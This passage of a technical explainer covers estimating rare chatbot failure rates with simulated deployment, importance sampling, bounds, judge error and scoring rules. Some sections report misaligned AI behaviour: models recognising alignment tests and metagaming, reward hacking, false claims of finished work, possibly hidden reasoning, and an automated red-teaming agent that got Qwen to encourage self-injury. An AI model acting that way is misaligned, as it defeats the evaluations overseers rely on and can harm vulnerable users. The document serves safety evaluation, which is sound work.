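Because outside evaluators have no access to OpenAI's logs, Sheahan and Carroll tried the same simulation on WildChat, a set of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. They had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 conversations, judged the results in 19 categories and compared the rates with those in production.

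Estimates from WildChat, the old public conversations, had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and 95% of them fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In the main paper, which covers three of the models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production data. The WildChat estimates correctly ranked two models by failure rate in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. They are accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but unreliable for choosing between two similar models.

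Errors were much larger in six categories, such as calculator hacking and false claims of finished work, that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agentic use (longer tasks with tools). They put the difference at about 37 times. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times over all eight misalignment categories, since six of the eight are the agentic ones. The finding that errors were larger in these categories therefore deserves more trust than the reported size of the difference.

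Evaluators outside a company also can't read a model's private reasoning, which helps a judge recognise deception. Hiding this reasoning raised the average error on misalignment from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled.

WildChat's main weakness for research on long histories is that about two thirds of its conversations have at most two user turns. In 3% of the sample, the user wrote only a greeting. An evaluator could reweight WildChat so that its topics match current use, but reweighting can't add stored memories or forty-turn conversations with tools if the data contain none.

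### Skewed sampling is still a proposal

Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample likely failures more often and then correct for the oversampling. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of this approach on real chatbot traffic and checked the results against production rates.

The closest work does not use importance sampling. The GPT-5.6 card reports that OpenAI still sampled uniformly in July, after leaving out conversations with images or other media. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal Codex tasks that used at least one tool and whose files it could restore. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misaligned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. OpenAI selected the tasks for practical reasons and did not use weights to relate the results to all traffic. Astra's reasoning also mentioned tests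 more often in the simulation than in the original traffic, which could distort the comparison.

The gap matters most for rare categories. If the GPT-5.4 simulation used all of the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, the self-harm forecast of 5.5 per 100,000 is based on about 11 failed replies, and the extremism forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 is based on two or three. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), puts the lowest rate it can measure at about one failure in 200,000 messages.

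A developer would only need to change the simulation to sample histories by risk score instead of uniformly. The developer could first test the method on a common failure category. At 110.2 failures per 100,000 turns, the 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations contain about 770 cases of disallowed sexual content, enough to estimate a reference rate with an error of about 4%. A risk-scored sample of 20,000 histories should reproduce that rate. This would show that the weights and the software work, but not whether the risk score finds the histories that lead to rarer failures.

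### Which histories to draw more often

To build a risk score, a developer needs to know where failures concentrate in real use. Published evidence is strongest on conversation topic, more limited on the user's state, and almost absent on conversation length.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) studied health conversations that people in India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan had with ChatGPT. It scored replies from 1 to 7 and counted a conversation as high-risk if its worst reply scored 3 or less. About one in five conversations were high-risk, although the median score was 6 in every country. The user's purpose was by far the strongest correlate of risk. Questions about a person's own symptoms, test results, medication or chronic illness were the most likely to get an unsafe answer, so a risk score should separate these from general health questions.

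The rate of one in five isn't comparable to OpenAI's rates per 100,000 turns, because it uses a much broader standard and counts conversations rather than turns. Scoring each conversation by its worst reply also makes long conversations look riskier. If every reply had a 5% chance of scoring 3 or less, independently of the others, about 10% of conversations with two replies would be high-risk, and about 40% of those with ten. The same effect raises the share of users with at least one high-risk conversation, which was between 52% and 62%.

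*Safety Nudges* (2026), a small field study, tested a tool that warns people about risks while they use a chatbot, and surveyed 45 of its users. Conversations about physical health made up under 6% of the sample, but the tool flagged 68.8% of their turns, compared with 57.8% for financial advice and 30.0% for legal advice. These rates overstate how well topic predicts bad answers from the model. Nine in ten of the health flags warned about relying on a chatbot for health or legal matters, so flagging depends largely on the topic and can happen even when the answer is good.

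The study also found that a conversation's purpose predicted the kind of risk better than how often the risk occurred. This supports a mixture with a separate component for each kind of failure, as in Hesterberg's oil example. Sampling by a single score for "sensitive topics" could oversample medical questions and still add few examples of failures such as false claims that work is finished.

*Who's in Charge?*, the largest field study, covers Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The first section gave its rate for the potential to distort a user's picture of reality. The study also measured two rarer risks. According to the technology news site The Decoder, severe potential for distorted value judgments appeared in 1 in 2,100 conversations, and severe potential for actions against the user's own values appeared in 1 in 6,000. Rates were highest in conversations about relationships,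 lifestyle, and health and wellness.

Anthropic also lists factors associated with higher rates in the study, including dependence on the chatbot in daily life and vulnerable circumstances, such as an acute crisis. Signs of severe vulnerability appeared in roughly 0.3% of conversations. But the study measured the potential for harm in an interaction, which depends on the user as well as the model. A high rate in a group shows that the situation is risky, but the tester still has to measure how often the model under test handles it badly.

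The gain from tilting the sample toward a group depends on how rare and how risky the group is. Suppose one topic makes up 6% of traffic and the model fails 20 times as often there as elsewhere. The square-root rule gives the topic 22% of the draws, and the variance falls by about a third. If the model instead fails 1,000 times as often with the 0.3% of users in severe difficulty, the rule gives them about 9% of the draws, and the variance falls by 70%. The multiples of 20 and 1,000 are invented for illustration. The examples suggest that tilting by topic alone is unlikely to reduce the variance much, and that a good score should combine topic, purpose and the user's state.

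Changes in a user's mood may be another useful signal. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using language models to find past conversations in which the user became steadily more upset, then to check whether ChatGPT had contributed. A risk score could use the same signal if it looked only at messages before the reply under test, because a user's reaction to that reply isn't available when the history is chosen.

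The evidence on length comes from artificial conversations. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), chatbots talked with simulated users who had various mental health vulnerabilities, and concerning behaviour increased on average with the number of turns. Individual conversations followed four patterns: some stayed at low risk, some worsened gradually, some went wrong just after the first turn and stayed bad, and others got worse and then recovered. A score that simply favours long histories would undersample the early failures.

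No published study of real traffic appears to show how the failure rate per reply changes with the number of turns. OpenAI could calculate this from conversations it has already judged by grouping the final replies according to their position in the conversation. Until a developer publishes such figures, a cautious proposal distribution would include conversations from every length range and adjust sampling rates mainly by the conversation's purpose and the user's state.

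## When a reweighted estimate can be trusted

The margin of error usually reported with a weighted estimate covers only random variation among the failures that the test sampled. The estimate can also be wrong because the test missed some failures, the judge mislabelled replies, the tester assumed the wrong deployment distribution, or the model behaved differently during testing than in deployment.

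### Failures that the test never draws

In the two-group example, the even split takes 5,000 of its 10,000 draws from ordinary histories, and those draws nearly always contain no failures. By the 3/n rule, zero failures in 5,000 draws is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 6 in 10,000 in that group. Ordinary histories make up 99.9% of use, so the overall rate could be as high as about 60 in 100,000, which is 60 times the estimate.

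The same test gives a much tighter lower bound. With 50 failures in 5,000 risky draws, the failure rate in the risky group is above 0.78% with 95% confidence. The overall rate is then at least 0.78 in 100,000, because any failures the test missed can only add to the total.

In general, if none of the missing failures would have had a weight above w, and n draws include none of them, the upper bound on their total contribution is about 3w/n. In the earlier example of a risk-scored log, histories with a score of zero had a weight of 2.09. If a test of 10,000 draws finds no failures among these histories, the upper bound on their contribution is 63 in 100,000, ten times the estimate of 6.3 in 100,000.

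Whatever the proposal, an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 that makes no assumption about where failures occur takes at least 300,000 draws, as many as direct sampling. This is because the probabilities under p and q both add up to 1, so at least one history must have a weight of 1 or more. A tester can use fewer draws only with outside evidence that certain histories are safe.

The tester can partly check the proposal against failures found in other ways, such as through user complaints or red-teaming. With a risk-scored log, the tester can look up the selection probability of any logged history without drawing it. If users have reported ten failures and the classifier gave four of those histories a score near zero, the proposal undersamples some type of history that leads to failure. But users report only the failures they notice, so finding no low scores among the reported failures is only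 weak evidence that the proposal covers the rest.

### A bound in one direction only

In 2025, the non-profit research lab Transluce introduced the *propensity bound*, which gives only a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's replies meet a criterion written in ordinary language, according to the lab's summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*.

The method draws replies to a fixed prompt from a proposal that shows the behaviour more readily than the target model. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) gives the value of each reply y as

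λS(y) + log p(y) − log q(y).

S is the grade for how well the reply shows the behaviour, and λ sets how much that grade counts. The other two terms together are the logarithm of the reply's importance weight.

Averaging these values gives a lower bound because the average of the logarithms of a set of numbers is never larger than the logarithm of their average. Suppose the proposal produces only failures, all with the top grade, which we can set to zero. If half of the replies have a weight of 1 in 10,000 and half have a weight of 1 in a million, the average weight is about 5 in 100,000. Averaging the logarithms of the weights and converting back gives 1 in 100,000.

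The bound is therefore often too low, but it is much more stable than an ordinary weighted estimate, because a single very large weight has little effect on an average of logarithms. It also remains valid when the proposal misses some failures. If the proposal reaches only half of the failures and covers those evenly, the bound is half the true rate.

Transluce uses the bound as a reward to train an agent that writes realistic prompts. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann explains that the signal from very rare behaviours is too sparse for reinforcement learning, and that sampling from a proposal makes the reward smoother. In one case, the agent wrote a message from an anxious and depressed user, and the model Qwen encouraged self-injury in its reply.

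A later version of the method also draws an ordinary reply from the target model. It keeps the higher of the two values and subtracts log 2, because picking the higher value could otherwise overstate the true figure by up to a factor of two.

The propensity bound applies to one prompt at a time, so it bounds r(h), not the failure rate μ. Nobody knows how often real users send the prompts that the agent writes. To get a lower bound on μ, a tester would have to compute the bound for histories with known frequencies and average over them.

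### Diagnostics that see only the drawn weights

Testers usually check a weighted sample by measuring how unequal its weights are, most often with the effective sample size. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) points out that the usual formula for effective sample size only approximates a more meaningful one. The better measure is the number of draws multiplied by the variance of a direct estimate and divided by the mean squared error of the weighted estimate, but nobody can calculate it in practice. The usual formula contains only the weights, so it gives the same value whether the tester is estimating the rate of self-harm failures or the average length of a reply.

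The largest weight's share of the total has the same limitation. A third diagnostic, the *Pareto shape statistic*, uses the whole upper tail of the weights. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) computes it as follows.

1. Take the largest weights. Their number is n/5 or 3√n, whichever is smaller, so 10,000 draws give 300.
2. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to these weights.
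3. Read off its shape parameter k, which is higher when very large weights are more common.

If k is below 0.5, the variance of the weights is finite. Between 0.5 and about 0.7, the variance is infinite, but the estimate is still useful if the tester replaces the largest weights with smoother values from the fitted curve. Above 0.7, the estimate and its margin of error become unreliable. At 1 or more, the mean weight is also infinite.

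Vehtari and colleagues also recommend a version that accounts for the outcome. For outcomes that can be zero, it multiplies each weight by √(1 + outcome²). Failures count as 1 and other replies as 0, so this raises the weights of failures by 41% and leaves the rest unchanged. When failures are rare, the two versions will usually be almost identical.

If a tester fit the curve to the weights of the failures alone, 50 failures would leave only ten weights for the tail. The method also pulls k toward 0.5 as strongly as ten observations would, so half of the estimate of k would come from that built-in assumption.

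All three diagnostics look normal in a typical run of the even split. The 50 failures have equal weights, and no weight in the test exceeds 2, so there is no heavy tail to detect. In an unlimited sample, the rare failures from ordinary histories would reduce the effective sample size to 1.2% of the number of failures, but in about 99.5% of tests the two are equal.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* demonstrates the problem with a toy example in which the proposal concentrates on one side of the failure region and seldom reaches the other. Most batches contain nothing from the rarely sampled side, so the measured inequality of the weights is far below its true value. The reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence measured on the same batches is close to its true value. It is an average over the proposal's own samples, so it is easy to measure, but the rarely sampled failures barely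 affect it.

*Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) describes the same problem with the estimated variance. Chatterjee and Diaconis say that a small estimated variance is necessary but not sufficient for an accurate result.

An estimate can be useful even when its effective sample size is low. *Iterative Unalignment* set a target effective sample size for its proposals of just 0.5% of all draws while failures were still rare in training, and 10% of the failures once they were common. Many of these proposals later gave useful estimates.

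### Mistakes by the judge

If the judge wrongly marked 1 in 10,000 harmless replies as a failure and the true failure rate were 1 in 100,000, direct sampling would measure a rate of about 11 in 100,000.

Reweighting leaves this average unchanged but makes individual tests vary more. The even split includes 5,000 ordinary draws, which produce 0.5 false alarms on average. About 61% of tests contain no false alarm from an ordinary history and give an estimate near 1 in 100,000. The other 39% contain at least one, and each false alarm adds 20 in 100,000 to the estimate. A tester who gets 21 in 100,000 can't tell from the estimate alone whether it reflects a mistake by the judge or a rare and important failure.

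The remedy, as at Pinterest, is for people to recheck the apparent failures, starting with those with the largest weights. In this example, the first reply they review accounts for 95% of the estimate, while each of the 50 failures from risky histories adds only 0.02 in 100,000.

If the judge flags too many replies to review, the tester can sample them with probability proportional to their weights. Multiplying the original estimate by the share that reviewers confirm then gives an unbiased corrected estimate. For example, if the judge's estimate is 8 in 100,000 and reviewers confirm 30 of 40 sampled replies, the corrected estimate is 6 in 100,000.

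Subtracting an average false alarm rate works much less well. If f is the false alarm rate and s is the share of real failures that the judge catches, then

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f).

If the measured failure rate is 11 in 100,000 and the judge catches every failure, the true rate depends heavily on the judge's false-alarm rate, f. The true rate is 1 in 100,000 if f is 10 in 100,000, but 2 in 100,000 if f is 9 and zero if f is 11. Estimating f to within 10% takes about 100 observed false alarms, which requires labelling roughly a million harmless replies.

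Rechecking the replies that the judge marked as failures doesn't find the failures it passed. If the judge misses a fifth of the failures in the risky group, about 12 are among the 4,950 replies it passed. Reviewing 1,000 of those at random would reveal two or three. A second, stricter judge can flag doubtful replies for people to read, but it won't find failures that both judges miss.

If people review a random tenth of the replies the judge passed, each failure they find must count ten times its usual weight. This works in the risky group, but in the ordinary group, where they review 1%, finding a single failure the judge missed would add 2,000 in 100,000 to the estimate. The review therefore can't measure the judge's misses there precisely enough to be useful.

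Comparing a forecast with production data doesn't expose a judge's labeling errors if the same judge labels both. Williams and colleagues used the same graders before and after release, so their comparison tests the simulation more than the graders. They also warn that detecting deception often depends on the model revealing its intent in its written reasoning. Future models may reason less legibly, skip important steps or learn to hide their intent.

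### An uncertain share of risky histories

An error in the assumed share of risky histories carries over directly to the estimate. The table also includes the sampling error. The test result is always 50 failures in 5,000 risky draws, and only the assumed share changes.

| Assumed share of real use | Contribution per 100,000 turns | 95% interval from sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.3 | 0.2–0.4 |
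| 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.7–1.3 |
| 0.3% | 3.0 | 2.2–4.0 |

If all three shares are plausible, the tester should report a range of about 0.2 to 4.0 in 100,000 for this group. Drawing a hundred times as many risky histories would narrow each interval to about 3% either side of its centre, but the centres would still range from 0.3 to 3.0.

It also helps to publish the failure rate within each group, so that readers who disagree about the share can substitute their own figure.

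An outside evaluator may face an even wider range. For the share of "users in crisis", they could defend either OpenAI's 0.01% of messages or Anthropic's 0.3% of conversations, because the two figures use different definitions and units.

A developer can estimate the share of conversations that are risky by running a classifier on its logs. The classifier will label some harmless conversations as risky, which makes the share too high. If the test draws its histories from the group labeled risky, those harmless conversations also lower the measured failure rate, and the two errors cancel. The errors may not cancel if a simulator writes the test histories, because the simulated group may contain a different mix of risky and harmless conversations.

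A group's share of traffic can change even if it was correct when measured. Williams and colleagues list new applications, world events, third-party tools, privacy changes and seasonal patterns as reasons why future conversations may differ from logged ones, and they describe their forecasts as conditional on the sampled traffic. Using the wrong population can make estimates less accurate, as the larger errors with WildChat's older conversations show. A developer can roughly estimate the plausible range for each group's share from how much it varied over the past few months, although a new product feature could move it outside that range.

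### When the model recognises a test

Importance weights correct for how often each history occurs, but they can't correct for a change in the model's behaviour. If a model recognises half of the artificial risky histories as tests and never fails in those, the estimated failure rate will be half of what it should be, even if the weights are accurate.

Williams and colleagues measured test recognition in three ways with GPT-5.2. The detector mentioned earlier classified conversations as real use or tests. One monitor looked for reasoning in which the model stated that it was in an alignment test, and another looked for *metagaming*, here meaning reasoning about the oversight process.

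| Measure | Real traffic | Replayed traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |
| Judged influence of metagaming on decisions, average from 0 to 100 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.25–72.7 |

The traditional tests included coding tasks, competition mathematics and scenarios designed to reveal scheming. The figures for replayed traffic come from GPT-5.2 answering histories from its own deployment, so a new model continuing an older model's conversations might detect more differences.

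A prompt can be recognisable as a test without the model thinking about being tested. The detector identified 99.9% of the competition mathematics problems as tests, but the model never mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning while solving them. The scheming scenarios had the highest rate of such mentions, 26.8%, but almost all of these came from one scenario about sabotaging a safety evaluation. The rate was 43.7% in that scenario and below 5% in most of the others.

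Evidence about the effect on behaviour is more limited. A monitor rated how far the model's reasoning about oversight had influenced its decisions. The ratings averaged 50.5 for the scheming scenarios and 72.7 for tests of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). If conversations without metagaming scored zero, those with it averaged roughly 67 in real traffic and 82 to 96 in the two groups of tests. Most of the gap in the overall averages therefore comes from how often metagaming occurs. But the ratings are one model's reading of another's reasoning, and they don't show whether the failure rate would rise or fall if the model couldn't recognise the test, or by how much.

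For a weighted test, these results favour replaying real risky histories over writing artificial ones. A tester who has to use artificial histories can check how easily a detector separates them from real conversations about the same topics. If it does so easily, the model under test may be able to as well.

Real conversations can also look like tests. Williams and colleagues report that most of the detector's false positives came from users informally trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. A risk-scored sample may contain many people probing the model's limits, which would raise the raw recognition rate. Weighting should bring the rate back to the level of ordinary traffic, so comparing the two is also a useful check on the weights.

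### Checking the whole procedure

The easiest check is to estimate something whose value is already known, such as the rate of a common failure. A tester with logs can also calculate the weighted share of each topic, language and conversation length in the sample and compare it with the share in the full log. A mismatch reveals a software error or a wrong selection probability, but these checks don't show whether the proposal reaches rare failures.

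Comparing two proposals tests coverage more directly, provided they draw on different information. One might use a classifier trained on past failures, and the other might sample from a list of situations that safety staff consider risky. The tester can then take each failure sampled from the first proposal and calculate the weight it would have had under the second. A very large weight means the second proposal was unlikely to produce that failure, a gap that would not have shown up in its own diagnostics.

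Disagreement between estimates from two proposals is more informative than agreement, because both proposals can miss the same failures. Disagreement is also more informative when comparing the two estimates that Reichherzer and colleagues take from a single batch.

Testers can check a weighted estimate against a direct sample, which doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what is risky. Suppose the weighted estimate is 1 in 100,000 and the tester also takes 10,000 direct draws. If the estimate is right, these will contain 0.1 failures on average, and the chance of two or more is about 0.5%. Two confirmed failures would be strong evidence against the estimate. If the weighted sample missed a kind of failure that occurs at a rate of 30 in 100,000, the direct sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one example, but at 3 in 100,000 the chance would be only 26%.

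After release, the developer can compare the estimate with production data. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts along with the scoring rule, the statistical tests and the measurement period, from 7 to 21 days after GPT-5.4's release. This record lets readers see what changed later. For example, the team corrected GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts from 74 to 267.7 per 100,000, which made the simulation look worse against the forecast that rates would stay the same.

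A forecast failure rate can be compared with the rate in production only if the failure occurs often enough to count. The comparison is also harder to interpret if the developer fixes a predicted failure before release, because a low production rate could then mean either that the fix worked or that the forecast was too high.

### Choosing a score

The best way to score an estimate depends on what the tester knows about the true rate. *Log error*, used in *Iterative Unalignment*, is the simplest option when a precise reference rate is available. It measures how many powers of ten separate the estimate from the reference, so an estimate ten times too high or too low scores 1.

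The *likelihood score* used by Williams and colleagues needs only the number of failures and the number of turns. It suits production data because it allows for chance in small counts. With only three failures, the observed rate has a relative error of about 58%, so an apparent error of a factor of two may be due to chance.

A forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty if one failure occurs. Williams and colleagues avoid this by adding half a failure to the count and one turn to the total. Zero failures in 200,000 simulated turns then gives a forecast of 0.25 failures per 100,000 turns. A weighted test has no simple count to adjust, so the tester would need another rule for estimates of zero, such as a minimum forecast chosen in advance.

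Parulekar and Liu introduced a third option in July 2026, the *Shifted-Power Bregman loss*. For a true rate μ and an estimate m, it is

∫ (t − μ)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, taken from μ to m.

The integral adds up the error along the path from the true rate to the estimate. Rates close to zero count more, especially when α is higher, so α controls how heavily the loss penalises underestimates. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu multiply the loss by μ^(α−2) to compare events of different rarity.

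The table shows the penalty under each score for an estimate that is off by a factor of ten. It includes the Itakura–Saito loss, which Wu and Hilton used in their experiments. For the likelihood score, the table gives the excess loss over a perfect forecast, divided by the true rate.

| Score | Ten times too low | Ten times too high | Estimate of zero | Proper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log error | 1.0 | 1.0 | Infinite | No |
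| Likelihood | 1.4 | 6.7 | Infinite if a failure occurs | Yes |
| Itakura–Saito | 6.7 | 1.4 | Infinite | Yes |
| Shifted-Power Bregman, α = 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Finite | Yes |

A score is *proper* if forecasters get the best expected result by reporting the average rate they expect. Suppose a tester thinks rates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million are equally likely. The average is 5.5 in a million, which is also the right rate for predicting the number of failures. Under a squared log error, the tester would get the best expected result by reporting 3.2 in a million.

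The likelihood score penalises a tenfold overestimate almost five times as heavily as a tenfold underestimate. For safety work, most people would want underestimates penalised more heavily. The Shifted-Power Bregman loss does this when α is above 1.5, but it needs a reference rate to set ε and to weight the events, so it suits benchmarks better than forecasts of live traffic.

The penalty for an estimate of zero also depends on how rare the event is. With Parulekar and Liu's settings for α = 1.5, the penalty is about 3,400 if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 but about 30 if it is 1 in a billion.

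For a release forecast, the likelihood score is the best main measure, reported separately for each category so that common failures don't hide errors in rare ones. For a benchmark with precise reference rates, log error is easier to read, but the Shifted-Power Bregman loss is better when methods often return zero. The tester should choose the score and its settings before seeing the results, because these choices can change which method ranks higher.

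### What to disclose

A published estimate should include the following information.

- The safety rule, the judge and the unit of the failure rate.
- The source and dates of the histories, any excluded traffic, and how the test handled stored memory.
- How the tester chose the proposal, the largest weight it allows, and whether the final draws were separate from the pilot runs.
- The number of draws and failures in each group, with the weights of the failures that contribute most.
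- A lower and an upper bound, including what the test can't rule out in groups where it found no failures.
- How many apparent failures and passed replies people rechecked, and how many labels they changed.
- The range of estimates over plausible shares of risky histories.
- How often a detector recognised the test histories as tests, compared with real traffic.
- The known rates that the method recovered, and the score for judging the forecast after release.
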